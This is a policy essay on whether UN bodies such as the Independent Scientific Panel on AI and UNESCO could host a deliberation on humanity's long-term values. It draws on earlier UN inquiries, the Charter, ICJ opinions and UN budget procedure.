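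The separation is also less clean in practice than Bengio describes. The members write that the "most urgent governance shift required" is to regulate the systems that spread persuasive content instead of policing individual posts. Ressa called this the report's strongest directional claim. The claim is hard to read as purely factual, but few governments will complain, because it rests on a commitment to democracy and human rights that they have already formally accepted. The members also had to choose which of many risks were "most pressing", and evidence alone cannot rank a threat to privacy against a threat to jobs, because the ranking also depends on how much each matters.

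The Holy See, which attends the Assembly as an observer, made a related point on 19 June. Its delegate argued that technology is never neutral, because every system embodies choices about what to measure and what to ignore. The delegate said people should therefore ask "what vision of the human person and society" developers have built into it. Ressa thanked the delegate and said that the members had read and discussed Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, but she did not say what they thought of it.

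Ressa and Bengio both warned that policymakers who wait for conclusive evidence about AI may find it is too late to act. This "evidence dilemma" gives governments a reason to discuss goals early. People need data to learn whether chatbots make children lonelier, but they can discuss what they want childhood to be like before the results arrive.

### Doubts about independence

Guterres introduced the Panel as "fully independent" in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The members also describe themselves as independent, but their report gives little evidence of it. The front of the report lists each member's name and country but no employer, and states that everyone serves in a personal capacity. Readers can learn from this how members are supposed to behave, but not what interests they have.

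Some of those interests are substantial. Joëlle Barral has directed research at Google DeepMind, Silvio Savarese has been chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. They know things about AI that few academics do, and excluding them would have made the Panel less competent, but they also have a stake in what governments conclude.

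The European Union asked on 19 June how the Panel managed conflicts of interest, given its members' links to technology companies and national research institutes. Ressa listed safeguards: disclosures that members keep up to date, confidentiality rules, and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. She said that when someone worries about undue influence, the members are "very transparent about it among the panel".

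These rules may work well, but outsiders have to trust that they do. The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and afterwards, but it does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. States set a stricter rule for donors to the Panel, who must allow their contributions to be made public.

The Panel's members rely heavily on the *International AI Safety Report*, an earlier assessment that Bengio also chaired, so on some subjects the Panel provides less of a second opinion than its size suggests. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel was independent even of the UN, but the members start from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum" for risks of this kind, and later suggest a UN-based platform. They may be right about both, but a sceptic in Washington would not regard either as a neutral scientific finding.

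Independence would matter even more if the Panel took up values. Other researchers can repeat a test of whether an AI system deceives its users, but they have no similar way to check a decision about how much space to give each moral tradition. Readers would therefore need to know a good deal about the people who made that decision.

### How the climate panel treated ethics

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has already worked on ethics under a similar restriction. It too describes its reports as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Its 2014 assessment of ways to limit climate change included a chapter by Charles Kolstad, Kevin Urama and colleagues, *Social, Economic and Ethical Concepts and Methods*. Its authors were mostly economists but included two philosophers, John Broome and Lukas Meyer.

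The authors explained that a scientific body should consider ethics because governments want to know what they should do about climate change. Any answer depends on ethical judgements, such as how much the present generation owes to later ones. The authors set out the main ideas people use to make these judgements, covering responsibility for past emissions, the rights of future people, the value of nature apart from its use to humans, and whether it is better for more people to exist.

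Their treatment of discounting shows how such a chapter can help. Economists usually reduce the weight of a future harm by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. In a hypothetical example, a flood will do $1 million of damage in 200 years.

| Yearly discount | What the damage counts for today |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 |
| 1% | about $137,000 |
| 3% | about $2,700 |

Part of the discount rate reflects an expectation that later people will be richer, which economists can try to forecast. Another part reflects how much less, if at all, people's welfare should count simply because they live later. That is a moral question, and a government that adopts a 3% rate takes a position on it, even if it doesn't notice. Separating the two parts enabled readers to see which part of a disagreement was about facts.

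The authors did not choose a moral theory or tell governments how much warming was too much. They drew mainly on academic philosophy and economics, so they were not reporting what the world's people believe. The chapter also did not start a deliberation among governments, whose delegates approve each IPCC summary line by line. The approved summary included a few sentences acknowledging that climate policy involves value judgements. Broome later described how delegates had haggled over its passages on ethics. Bengio cited this kind of bargaining, the "political wrangling" over IPCC summaries, as a reason to keep values out of the Panel's work.

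Governments do not approve the AI Panel's text, which gives it an advantage here. Its members write that they "exercised full discretion" over the content. If they wrote a chapter like Broome's, delegates could complain about it but not cut it.

### A brief on disagreement about values

The Panel could best serve this purpose with a thematic brief that maps disagreement about what AI should be for. Its members would not need permission, because states let them decide which briefs are necessary. They describe their task as documenting "consensus and disagreements". A faithful account of why people disagree would also be less prescriptive than their advice on regulating persuasive content. Even Bengio's distinction allows for it, since what values people hold and what reasons they give for them are matters of fact.

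The planned brief on child safety would be a good place to start. The Preliminary Report mentions a concern that AI toys could displace the human contact that young children need. A brief on the subject could include several kinds of finding.

| Possible finding about AI carers for young children | Does it fit the mandate? |
|---|---|
| How children who spend hours a day with an AI toy differ in speech and attachment | Yes, once researchers have done the studies |
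| How many parents in each country would object, and on what grounds | Yes, as survey evidence |
| Which reasons philosophers and religious thinkers give, and where these conflict | Probably, as a synthesis of existing scholarship |
| Whether a child loses something valuable even when every measured outcome is good | No, because the members would have to take a side |

The third row would help a later deliberation most, but it is also where the Panel is weakest, with only one professional philosopher. The resolution allows members to consult outside experts informally, and Bengio has said they may set up a way to do so. However, a brief that relied mostly on informal advice would have less authority than one by people the Assembly had appointed.

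The members warn that existing research on AI's effects comes mainly from rich, English-speaking countries. Work on the ethics of AI has a similar slant, and many traditions pass on their ideas about a good life through teaching, ritual and stories, which a search of academic journals would miss. A map based on published research could therefore make the disagreement look like one among Western academics. To correct this, the members would need to gather testimony, which is close to the new research that ICC wanted states to rule out.

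The panel's subject matter is also limited, since every brief must concern the opportunities, risks or impacts of AI. The members could discuss whether a machine should bring up a child, or whether people should build AI systems that improve themselves with little human control. They could discuss the value of wilderness or of a minority language only where AI affects it.

Governments might also object. India has called for strict adherence to the mandate, and a cautious delegation could make the same argument here. From September 2027, states may decide whether the Panel continues, so members who want it to continue have a reason to avoid an unfamiliar subject in the months before that decision. A request from a group of states would give these members some protection, especially if developing countries led it, because the brief would then be harder to dismiss as the private interest of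 a few philosophers.

Even a very good brief would still be an assessment. The people writing it might change their minds, but readers would receive a finished document, and nobody would have to reply. It would help deliberation most if people met to argue over it, for example in a citizens' assembly before a session of the Dialogue. The main positions would already be set out, so participants could spend their time on the reasons behind them.

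## Earlier UN inquiries into shared values

UN bodies have convened discussions of values before, with very different participants. In the 1990s they consulted eminent individuals, then philosophers. In 2020 the UN consulted the general public. At about the same time UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture, asked experts and then diplomats to agree on an ethics for AI. Smaller efforts included a UN seminar on the ethical and spiritual dimensions of social progress, held before the Copenhagen social summit of 1995.

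### The World Commission on Culture and Development

The idea for this commission came from Nordic diplomats at UNESCO. In the 1980s the Brundtland Commission had persuaded governments to consider the economy and the environment together, and the diplomats wanted a similar group to do the same for culture. In 1991 UNESCO's General Conference, where all its member states vote, asked for an independent commission, and the UN General Assembly approved the request a few weeks later. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, a former UN Secretary-General, became the commission's chair in November 1992.

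About a dozen people served with him, including the economists Mahbub ul Haq of Pakistan and Celso Furtado of Brazil, the Japanese anthropologist Chie Nakane, the Russian film director Nikita Mikhalkov and the Sámi leader Ole-Henrik Magga. Claude Lévi-Strauss, Derek Walcott and Elie Wiesel were among the honorary members. Their backgrounds were much more varied than those of the Beyond GDP group.

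States had asked the commission for proposals on meeting cultural needs "in the context of development". The commission's own summary, *Notre diversité créatrice* (1996), says these terms left its members free to interpret the task. They used that freedom to ask whether economic growth is valuable in itself or only as a means to something else, which is a question about ultimate ends, and no government stopped them. They answered that most people want goods and services because these give them the freedom to live as they choose, and that culture shapes what people choose to live for.

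The first chapter of the World Commission on Culture and Development's *Our Creative Diversity* (1995) is called "A new global ethics" and takes up 20 of its 302 pages. In *A New Global Ethics* (2019), an English summary of the chapter, the members ask "What is our purpose?" and then propose five ethical "pillars":

- human rights and responsibilities;
- democracy and civil society;
- the protection of minorities;
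- peaceful resolution of conflicts and fair negotiation;
- equity between generations.

These five rules are about living together and leave the question of purpose open. Two people could accept all of them and still disagree about whether their descendants should settle other planets or keep the Earth's wild places as they are.

The members may have had little to argue about, because by their own account each began the work in 1993 already convinced that cultures have equal worth, that fairness is necessary and that people everywhere want a better world. These convictions helped them write a report together, but they also conflict, since some cultures reject minority rights or democracy. *Between universalism and relativism* (2008), an anthropological critique, describes the report as a heroic and often skilful attempt to steer between universalism and relativism.

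They wanted civil society groups to have a permanent world forum at UN headquarters, and raised the possibility of a directly elected assembly of the world's peoples, which they admitted might seem visionary. They also called for a world summit on culture and development within five years. Heads of state would have met thinkers, artists and intellectuals there to exchange ideas, which is close to what a deliberation on long-term values would need.

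The summit did not take place. UNESCO published the report with a reminder that it came from an independent commission, not from either organisation, and invited member states to respond. At a 1998 conference on cultural policy in Stockholm, governments endorsed the Commission's principles on how culture affects the success of development policies, according to a later United Nations report. UNESCO's 2001 declaration on cultural diversity also cited the Commission in support of its definition of culture. Governments used the parts about culture and development, but the global ethics had no obvious place in any ministry's work.

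### The Universal Ethics Project

UNESCO's Division of Philosophy and Ethics took up the subject next, under the Korean philosopher Yersu Kim, who directed it from 1995 to 2000. According to the Korean Alumni Biographies Project's *Yersu Kim*, the Division had a mandate to work towards an "ethical minimum", a set of shared values that would help countries live side by side economically, socially and culturally.

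Several groups were looking for something similar. In 1993 religious leaders meeting in Chicago issued a declaration on a global ethic by the Swiss theologian Hans Küng, who also took part in UNESCO's programme. The Greek philosopher Myrto Dragona-Monachou (1999) reports in *Ethics and Religion for a Global Multicultural Society* that the American philosopher Sissela Bok thought the declaration went well beyond a minimum, because it rejected every form of egoism and demanded more self-denial than most people could manage.

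Her objection shows how few values a shared minimum can contain. Suppose one tradition prizes honesty, courage and obedience, and another prizes honesty, courage and independence. They share two values. If a third prizes honesty but not courage, all three share only one. Adding a tradition can shorten the list or leave it unchanged, but cannot lengthen it unless somebody changes their mind. A short list is useful for keeping the peace, but people deliberating about the distant future would want to discuss the values that had been left out.

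Kim launched the Universal Ethics Project in March 1997. The philosophers met in Paris and again in Naples that year. UNESCO's *The Universal Ethics Project*, a preliminary report, includes an archive of participants' contributions, which keeps individual arguments that a joint text would leave out. *A Common Framework for the Ethics of the 21st Century* appeared in October 1999, after two years of conferences and research.

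The participants were free to change their minds, but Kim seems to have kept his main view. In 1990 he had argued that a culture's identity is its attempt to combine ideas and values in the best way for the problems it faces, a position one commentator called "evolutionary universalism". Years after the project ended, he developed the same idea in *Entwicklung von Universalität*, which describes universal values as an ideal towards which cultures can develop by learning from one another. He thinks that any claim to have found such values must remain open to correction, and that declaring human rights universal beyond question makes people less willing to accept them. His view is much closer to the long reflection than a fixed minimum would be.

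States never adopted the framework. Santa Clara University's *A Global Ethic and The United Nations* describes Kim's programme as an effort to draft an "Ethics Charter for the Twenty-first Century", but governments would have had to negotiate a charter. UNESCO decided instead to send the text to the UN General Assembly as part of its contribution to the 2001 Year of Dialogue among Civilizations.

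Governments do not appear to have explained their lack of interest, but the most likely reason is that nothing required them to respond. UNESCO staff had run the project, and Kim returned to Korea in 2000, soon after the text was finished. The project also had no powerful supporters. It co-sponsored a Won Buddhism conference on universal ethics with Costa Rica's mission to the UN, and its other supporters were mostly religious and peace groups. An ethical minimum also gave governments little reason to act, because human rights treaties already contained the values that such a search was most likely to find.

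### The UN75 consultation

Guterres took a different approach in January 2020, when he began UN75, a year-long consultation for the UN's 75th anniversary that asked ordinary people about their hopes and fears for the future. His special adviser, Fabrizio Hochschild, argued that instead of trying to change public opinion, "we should be letting public opinion change us" (The Global Observatory, 2020).

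Robert Bosch Stiftung's *UN75*, written at an interim stage, describes five ways the organisers collected material: an open survey, group dialogues, separate opinion polls of 50,000 people in 50 countries, an analysis of social and traditional media in 70 countries, and a review of research. By the end, more than 1.5 million people had taken part, according to the United Nations' *Shaping Our Future Together*.

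Most of them answered the survey, which took about a minute. UNDP, the UN's development programme, counts more than 1.3 million responses. Respondents answered questions about their priorities for recovering from the pandemic, the trends they thought would matter most, the importance of cooperation between countries, and whether people would be better or worse off in 2045. They were also asked what they most wanted to see in 25 years. The UN did not ask as many people about the future they wanted in any other exercise described here.

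Respondents mostly mentioned familiar goods. In the short term they wanted better access to health care, safe water and education, and their largest long-term worry was the climate and the natural environment. Devex's *UN is necessary but still abstract for most people, public surveys show* reports that 49% expected people to be better off in 2045 and 32% expected them to be worse off. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Shaping Our Future Together* (2021) quotes another figure, which Guterres emphasized, of 97% support for international cooperation.

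That last figure should be treated with caution because anyone could take the open survey, and people who like the UN were probably more willing to do so. For example, if 60% of the public favoured cooperation and these people were twice as likely as the rest to respond, they would make up 75% of responses (120 out of every 160). Collecting a million more responses in the same way would not correct the error. A random sample of 1,000 people would usually come within about three percentage points of the truth, so the separate polls of 50,000 people are better evidence of public opinion than the survey of 1.3 million.

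Even with a perfect sample, the survey would have had the same limit as the Beyond GDP group's preferred method, because respondents neither gave reasons nor heard any. People could do both in the dialogues. Hochschild said there had been more than 3,500 of these in about 100 countries, with hundreds of thousands of participants. The dialogues could well have changed some people's minds, but the headline results came from the survey, which recorded opinions people already had.

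Governments adopted their anniversary declaration, with 12 commitments, in September 2020, before the UN published the consultation's final report in January 2021. IISD's *UN75 Initiative Presents Final Report, Enters New Stage* reports that the organisers then matched participants' ideas and priorities to those commitments. This helped officials to show that governments and the public wanted similar things, but it left out any idea that fitted none of the commitments. Guterres still drew on the consultation for *Our Common Agenda*, so it had some influence on the proposals that led to the Pact.

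### Drafting an ethics for AI

UNESCO's work on AI had a much firmer basis. In November 2019 its General Conference decided that states should have an international instrument on the ethics of AI, and asked for a draft within two years. In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all the agency's regions. They worked online because of the pandemic and finished UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) by mid-May. They revised it after a public consultation that summer, and member states received the new draft in September.

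The draft contained four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. The values were respect for human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. These go beyond technical safety, and people could have discussed any of them for years.

Forty-eight states sent written comments. In April 2021 about 300 people, representing 102 member states and 49 observers, began negotiating but got through only a small part of the text in a week. The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, then organised extra talks. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), delegates spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments, and each country could give reasons for its proposals. That averages about eight minutes per amendment, which compares well with the Dialogue's session in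 Geneva, where speakers had three minutes and rarely replied to one another.

Some of the disputes involved questions of value. The draft said that AI systems should not have legal personality, and most states strongly agreed. Japan warned against closing the discussion, because there was no international consensus and the question might become important later. The United Kingdom asked about the source of the ideas in another passage, on living in interconnected societies. They came from Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become fully human through their relations with others. The rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, cited three scholars in reply but recorded no discussion of whether the philosophy was right.

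Delegates made many concessions, but there is little sign that they persuaded one another. Geingos praised them for withdrawing amendments that "received no support". A delegate may withdraw an amendment because it lacks support and still think it correct. In one debate, several states feared that ethics might come to replace human rights law. The leader of the expert group told them that nobody intended this and that ethical reflection could help people understand new issues, but they still insisted that human rights law rank clearly above ethical principles.

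Their caution is understandable because a government could use a vague ethical principle to excuse violating a specific right. Russia and Iran had asked to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights, and the other states refused. But the hierarchy also limits future discussions under the Recommendation. Participants may ask what ethics adds to existing rights, but they would have difficulty getting others to consider the view that one of those rights is based on a mistake.

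In the rapporteur's report, Geingos named the countries that objected and usually gave their arguments, unlike the ambassadors who later led the talks on the Declaration on Future Generations. The AI talks therefore show that governments can accept a public record of disagreement alongside a text adopted by consensus, at least when the text is not binding.

The General Conference adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. The published text (UNESCO, 2021) opens with a reference to AI's effects on "the human mind". UNESCO has since concentrated on putting the Recommendation into practice. It has helped dozens of governments carry out "readiness assessments", which examine whether a country has the laws, skills and institutions to apply the text, and it holds a regular forum on the ethics of AI. In the Compact, states used the Recommendation as one reference point for what AI should achieve.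 Officials now treat the Recommendation's four values as settled and ask how well each country applies them.

### When governments took over

| Inquiry | How far it could ask about ends | Who exchanged reasons | When governments became involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Commission | Very far, because members interpreted their own task | A small group of eminent people | After the report, when they chose what to use |
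| Universal Ethics Project | As far as a shared minimum | Philosophers | They received the text but did not adopt it |
| UN75 | One broad question about 2045 | People in the dialogues | They adopted commitments before the final results |
| AI Recommendation | Values for a single technology | Experts, then delegates | From the second draft onwards |

The World Commission's mandate was on culture and development, but its members still asked what growth is for, so wording was not the main obstacle. The Envoy's terms of reference or the Dialogue's list of subjects might be interpreted as broadly if the people in charge wanted to do so. But it helped the commissioners that they were independent and that states had asked them for ideas rather than help with carrying out an existing text.

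The most open inquiries also had the least effect on governments, but four cases are too few to establish a rule. The difference could also be explained by how the inquiries were set up. UNESCO's member states had to read the AI text because they had ordered it, set a deadline and expected to vote on it, whereas nobody had arranged for them to vote on a global ethics. A sponsor who wanted governments to take notice of a new deliberation would therefore need them to agree beforehand to respond to its conclusions, as the Welsh government was ready to do with its national conversation.

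In negotiating such an agreement, as in the Dialogue's planned negotiation, delegates may guard their positions, and experts may start to write what delegates will accept. It would be safer to ask governments for a public reply than for a negotiated version. They could then explain why they reject a conclusion without removing it from the record.

None of the four inquiries provides good evidence about whether people change their values when they meet to discuss them. The organisers of UN75 could have asked participants in some dialogues the same questions before and after, and published the difference, as researchers who study citizens' assemblies routinely do. This would have cost little and tested one of the assumptions behind the long reflection, that discussion changes people's values at all.

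### UNESCO as a host

UNESCO has the clearest claim of any UN agency to work on ethics. During the AI talks, states cut other organisations from a list of UNESCO's partners but kept three of UNESCO's own bodies because of their "specific and relevant ethical mandate". One is the International Bioethics Committee, which has 36 independent experts. Another is the Intergovernmental Bioethics Committee, whose 36 member states examine the experts' advice. The third, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, is also an expert group, and its remit extends to the environment and AI.

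These bodies already deal with some of the irreversible steps that concern Ord. In 2015 the International Bioethics Committee called for a moratorium on heritable gene editing. UNESCO also works on endangered languages, cultural heritage and nature reserves, so it could host a discussion of a minority language or a wild river without connecting it to AI. The division between the two bioethics committees also helps, because experts can finish an argument before governments respond to it.

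UNESCO's mandate and expertise suit the role of host better than those of any body that states have created or considered since 2024. The Dialogue and the Panel are limited to AI, and the Envoy would have been limited to the Declaration.

UNESCO's way of working is less encouraging. At a meeting in Paris, Francesco Follo, the Holy See's observer at UNESCO, complained that the agency reduced moral problems to technical questions and paid too little attention to whether its norms were universal. Catholic News Agency reported that he wanted more philosophical reflection on why people should respect human beings at all. Follo had his own answer in mind, but his criticism also fits UNESCO's work after 2021, when it turned a text about values into an assessment of national readiness.

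Money and membership are the larger worry. UNESCO has 194 member states and spends roughly $900 million a year from compulsory dues and voluntary contributions. The United States gave notice in July 2025 that it would leave, effective 31 December 2026, and Nicaragua has also given notice. The American share of UNESCO's total funding had fallen to about 8%, from around a fifth before the previous US withdrawal in 2018, so the agency should survive the loss. But the State Department justified leaving by accusing UNESCO of promoting divisive social and cultural causes, and it would be easy to accuse a deliberation on humanity's ultimate values of the same thing.

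Moving the discussion to New York would not avoid the problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?* describes a wider American retreat from UN agencies and initiatives. According to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), the United States is leaving more than 30 UN bodies and owed the UN's regular budget $1.31 billion at the end of September, equal to 38% of that budget for 2026.

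The United States could contribute to a UNESCO discussion without being a member. It was also outside the agency in 2021, but still attended the negotiations on AI as an observer. American experts, universities and companies could take part even if their government stayed away, though the government would then find it easier to dismiss the conclusions.

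## How a UN mandate can be widened

The Dialogue, the Panel and any future Envoy would need either to interpret their existing mandates broadly or to get new tasks from states. A body can sometimes do the first, as the World Commission on Culture and Development did. States can also create a new body or add a task to an existing one, and they will have a chance to add one to the Dialogue's mandate when they review the Compact. The UN Charter permits all of this, so the main obstacles are political and financial.

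### What the Charter allows

Four articles of the United Nations Charter matter most.

| Article | What it provides | How states could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The General Assembly may discuss any question within the Charter's scope | Debate what present people owe to later ones, and why |
| 13 | The Assembly initiates studies to promote cooperation in cultural, educational, health and other fields | Commission a study of how different traditions view changes to human biology |
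| 22 | The Assembly may establish the subsidiary bodies it considers necessary | Create a temporary forum or a permanent commission |
| 98 | The Secretary-General performs tasks that the Assembly and other main organs assign | Ask for a worldwide consultation and a report |

The Charter's scope is wide. Under Article 1, the UN's purposes include cooperation on international problems of an "economic, social, cultural, or humanitarian character". Heritable gene editing would easily qualify, because a child born with edited genes in one country may later have children in another. The question of how an individual should live would be harder to present as an international problem.

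Article 2(7) of the UN Charter forbids the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". Russia's amendment to the Pact relied on the same idea, and a government could use it to argue that religion or family life is its own affair. But the General Assembly has long treated discussing a matter as different from intervening in it. It debated apartheid for decades, although South Africa objected that apartheid was a domestic matter.

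### Two opinions of the International Court of Justice

The UN has some powers that its Charter does not list. After gunmen killed the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem in 1948, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation when a state was responsible for harm to its staff. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the judges answered that it could, including on behalf of the victims. They reasoned that the UN has, "by necessary implication", the powers essential to its duties. They considered this power essential because the UN sends staff on dangerous missions, and staff who had to rely on their own governments for protection would lose their independence.

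In his *Dissenting Opinion* (1949), the American judge Green Hackworth denied that the UN had any implied power to bring claims for victims. He would have allowed the UN only those implied powers it needs to use the powers the Charter expressly grants.

On either view, the implied powers doctrine would give an Envoy little authority to raise questions of value without asking states first, because such discussions are not really essential to helping governments apply the Declaration. The Assembly hardly needs implied powers, because Article 10 already lets it discuss almost anything.

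The second opinion, *Certain Expenses* (1962), arose because several states, including the Soviet Union and France, had refused to pay for peacekeeping forces that they thought the UN had no proper authority to send. The Assembly asked whether all members had to share the costs, and most of the judges held that they did. The majority called the UN's purposes "broad indeed", though not unlimited, and said that an action is presumed lawful if the UN can reasonably present it as serving one of them. They also observed that the UN has no procedure for striking down a resolution, so each organ must at first decide for itself what it may do.

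A majority in the Assembly therefore has broad freedom, and a state that thinks the majority has exceeded the Charter has no obvious place to appeal. The judges also allowed the Assembly to pay for its decisions by dividing the cost among members under the usual formula or a special one, by using voluntary contributions, or by combining these methods.

The Assembly can therefore lawfully convene and fund a consultation on long-term values, though no government would have to take part, admit the organisers to its territory or accept the conclusions. Members may also keep refusing to pay after losing the legal argument, as the Soviet Union and France did after 1962. Under the Charter, a member that owes two full years' contributions loses its vote, but in 1964 the Assembly avoided enforcing that rule by going almost an entire session without voting.

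### A proposal at the 2028 meeting

Suppose that at the September 2028 meeting on future generations, 15 members of the Group of Friends propose that the Secretary-General run a three-year consultation on what people today should try to preserve for those who live centuries from now, and what they should leave open. The organisers would hold hearings in every region, bring together citizens chosen by lot, and publish the participants' reasons and disagreements in 2031. The consultation would cost $2 million a year, a figure invented for this example.

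**Sponsorship.** Any member state can submit a draft resolution. The 2028 meeting has the narrower task of reviewing implementation, so the sponsors would probably submit their draft separately to the General Assembly that autumn.

They would also have to write a concept note under the UN General Assembly resolution *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (31 March 2026). The note must explain the proposal's rationale, expected impact, likely cost and timetable, and describe existing mandates on the subject. It is for information only, so a weak note would not block the draft. But it would help opponents, who could point out, for example, that UNESCO already works on ethics.

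"Expected impact" is the hardest heading to fill in, because nobody can state the results of an open discussion in advance. The sponsors could promise a public record of reasons and a written reply from each government willing to give one. Promising a set of agreed principles instead would make the result easier to measure, but it would turn the deliberation into a negotiation from the start.

**Negotiation.** The proposal is most likely to fail during negotiation, and it could fail without anyone opposing it. A delegation that disliked the words "long-term values" could suggest replacing them with "the needs and interests of future generations", which every government has already accepted. Another might add that the consultation should support whatever goals replace the SDGs. After a few such changes, states could adopt by consensus a consultation on how to carry out the Declaration rather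 than on long-term values. The annual forum in the Declaration's first draft shrank in much the same way.

The sponsors could refuse the changes and ask for a vote. Opponents could then propose amendments, or move that the Assembly take no decision. The Pact's supporters used such a motion against Russia in 2024, and it would work equally well against this draft.

**Budget implications.** Under the Assembly's rules, states cannot vote on a resolution that will cost money until the budget committee, called the Fifth Committee, has had an opportunity to report on its effect on the budget. The Secretary-General's staff first estimate the cost, and a small advisory committee examines the estimate before it goes to the Fifth Committee, where all 193 states have a seat.

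The sponsors might try to avoid this fight by asking the Secretary-General to do the work "within existing resources", as states did for the Dialogue and the Panel. However, staff would struggle to fit three years of hearings around their other duties. Both sides could cite the March 2026 resolution, in which states encouraged the Secretary-General to absorb costs where appropriate but also agreed to pay for mandates that existing budgets cannot cover.

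The UN's budget committee, the Fifth Committee, usually settles the next year's budget in December, so the sponsors would have about three months to secure funding. Its members customarily seek consensus, which lets a few determined states hold out for cuts. The consultation would cost about 0.06% of the UN's 2026 regular budget, but states declined to fund the Envoy's office, which would have cost roughly half as much.

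Under Article 18 of the Charter, most resolutions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, while budgetary questions need two-thirds. Suppose 100 states vote for both a resolution mandating a consultation and its budget, 60 vote against and 33 abstain. Abstentions do not count, so the resolution passes with 100 of 160 votes. The budget needs 107 and fails, which would leave the consultation with a mandate but no regular funding. Opponents could also ask the Assembly to require two-thirds for the resolution itself, but that would take a majority vote.

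Even if the sponsors won both votes, states would have approved money only for 2029. Supporters would have to defend the consultation again in each of the next two budgets, perhaps after some of the governments that sponsored it had lost office.

### The Brundtland Commission

In 1983 states took a different route, which avoided most of these difficulties. The governing council of the UN's environment programme was preparing a long-term plan and wanted help from a special commission. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Process of preparation of the Environmental Perspective to the Year 2000* asked the Secretary-General to appoint the commission's chair and vice-chair, who would then select the other members.

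He chose Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, and Mansour Khalid, a former foreign minister of Sudan. States had asked that at least half of the members come from developing countries, and more than half did. The members also included William Ruckelshaus, who had run the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Vladimir Sokolov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Although the Cold War was still going on and many members were serving ministers, all of them took part as individuals.

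Voluntary contributions funded the commission. SourceWatch's *World Commission on Environment and Development* quotes the commission's own account, which lists Canada, Denmark, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland as the first funders. Switzerland was not yet a UN member. All eight governments later gave more than they had first pledged, and others, including Cameroon and Chile, contributed without conditions. The commission asked for no significant money from the UN's regular budget, so the budget committee had little spending to reject. The UN General Assembly's record of the decision (1983) shows that states adopted the resolution without a vote.

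#### How its members used their freedom

States only "suggested" the terms of reference, one of which was to help define "aspirational goals for the world community". No UN mandate since 2024 comes as close to covering what humanity should want in the long run.

In the World Commission on Environment and Development's *Our Common Future* (1987), Brundtland recalls that some people wanted to limit the commission to environmental issues, which she thought would have been "a grave mistake". At their first full meeting, in October 1984, the members adopted a mandate in their own words but promised to pay careful attention to the General Assembly's. They later considered debt, trade, population and weapons, and held public hearings on five continents.

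Brundtland also writes that the members joined with "different values and beliefs", and that their differences over population at first seemed unbridgeable. Three years later they signed a unanimous report. This is one of the few first-hand claims that people in a process begun by the UN reconsidered questions they deeply disagreed on. But she was praising her own team, and she did not explain who had changed their mind or about what. She admits that each member would have worded the report differently if writing alone, and the unanimous text does not show how.

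The members used most of their freedom to look for better strategies. They took for granted that people should escape poverty and that later generations should be able to do well, and asked how economies could grow without destroying the environment. They also called for changes in "social values", but expected education and public debate to bring these about. By then they had reached their conclusions and wanted others to adopt them, so this part of their work was closer to advocacy.

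#### Two reports instead of one

The most useful part of the precedent is the role it gave governments. A committee of government representatives told the commission early on what they hoped it would consider, and could comment on its emerging conclusions about the environment programme's work. But governments had agreed that the final report would not bind them, so they had little need to rewrite it.

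States negotiated their own document at the same time. On 11 December 1987 the UN General Assembly adopted it as the *Environmental Perspective to the Year 2000 and Beyond* (1987) and welcomed the commission's report in a separate resolution. A year later, states recalled both decisions in the General Assembly's *United Nations conference on environment and development* (1988), as they prepared for the 1992 summit in Rio.

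The commissioners could therefore write freely, and governments could still control what they signed. Governments had also planned from the start to use the report in a text they would adopt, which probably helped. The later commission on culture had similar independence, but there was no planned text in which governments would use its chapter on global ethics.

The sponsors of a consultation in 2028 could copy this arrangement. If eight governments split the hypothetical cost of $2 million a year equally, each would pay $250,000. The Secretary-General would appoint the chairs, the members would publish their report in 2031, and governments would respond in a separate document. States would still have to agree to the request and could narrow its wording, as before, but if its terms were only "suggested", the members could broaden them again.

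A commission of about 20 eminent people could not represent humanity's views, so it would also need hearings or a citizens' assembly. Rich countries provided most of the initial money for the Brundtland Commission, and a similar group of donors would attract more suspicion if the subject were ultimate values. Even small untied contributions from poorer countries would help.

### The UN's budget and its cash

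The sponsors would be asking for money from an organisation that is cutting its staff. The UN80 reforms consist of administrative savings, a review of mandates, and changes to the UN's structure. In October 2025 Guterres warned of a "race to bankruptcy" as he proposed a 2026 budget 15.1% below the previous year's (Mishra, *UN faces 'race to bankruptcy'*, 2025). States settled on $3.45 billion, a cut of about 7%, and the UN abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January 2026 (Foreign Policy In Focus, *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, 2026). For 2027 Guterres has proposed a further cut of $40.8 million, or 1.2%, with more relocations and lost posts (Global Issues, *'Need for UN has never been greater,' UN chief says*, 2026).

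An approved budget only authorizes spending, and members often pay their dues late or not at all. The United Nations reported that members owed its regular budget about $2.8 billion on 30 April 2026 and that it had enough cash to last until mid-August. By early July, only 119 of the 193 members had paid their dues for the year, according to The Hitavada's *'UN risks going broke by Aug end'* (2026). The two largest contributors, the United States and China, were both behind. The UN was still operating in September, but under strict cash-saving measures. Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026) put total unpaid dues at more than $6.5 billion.

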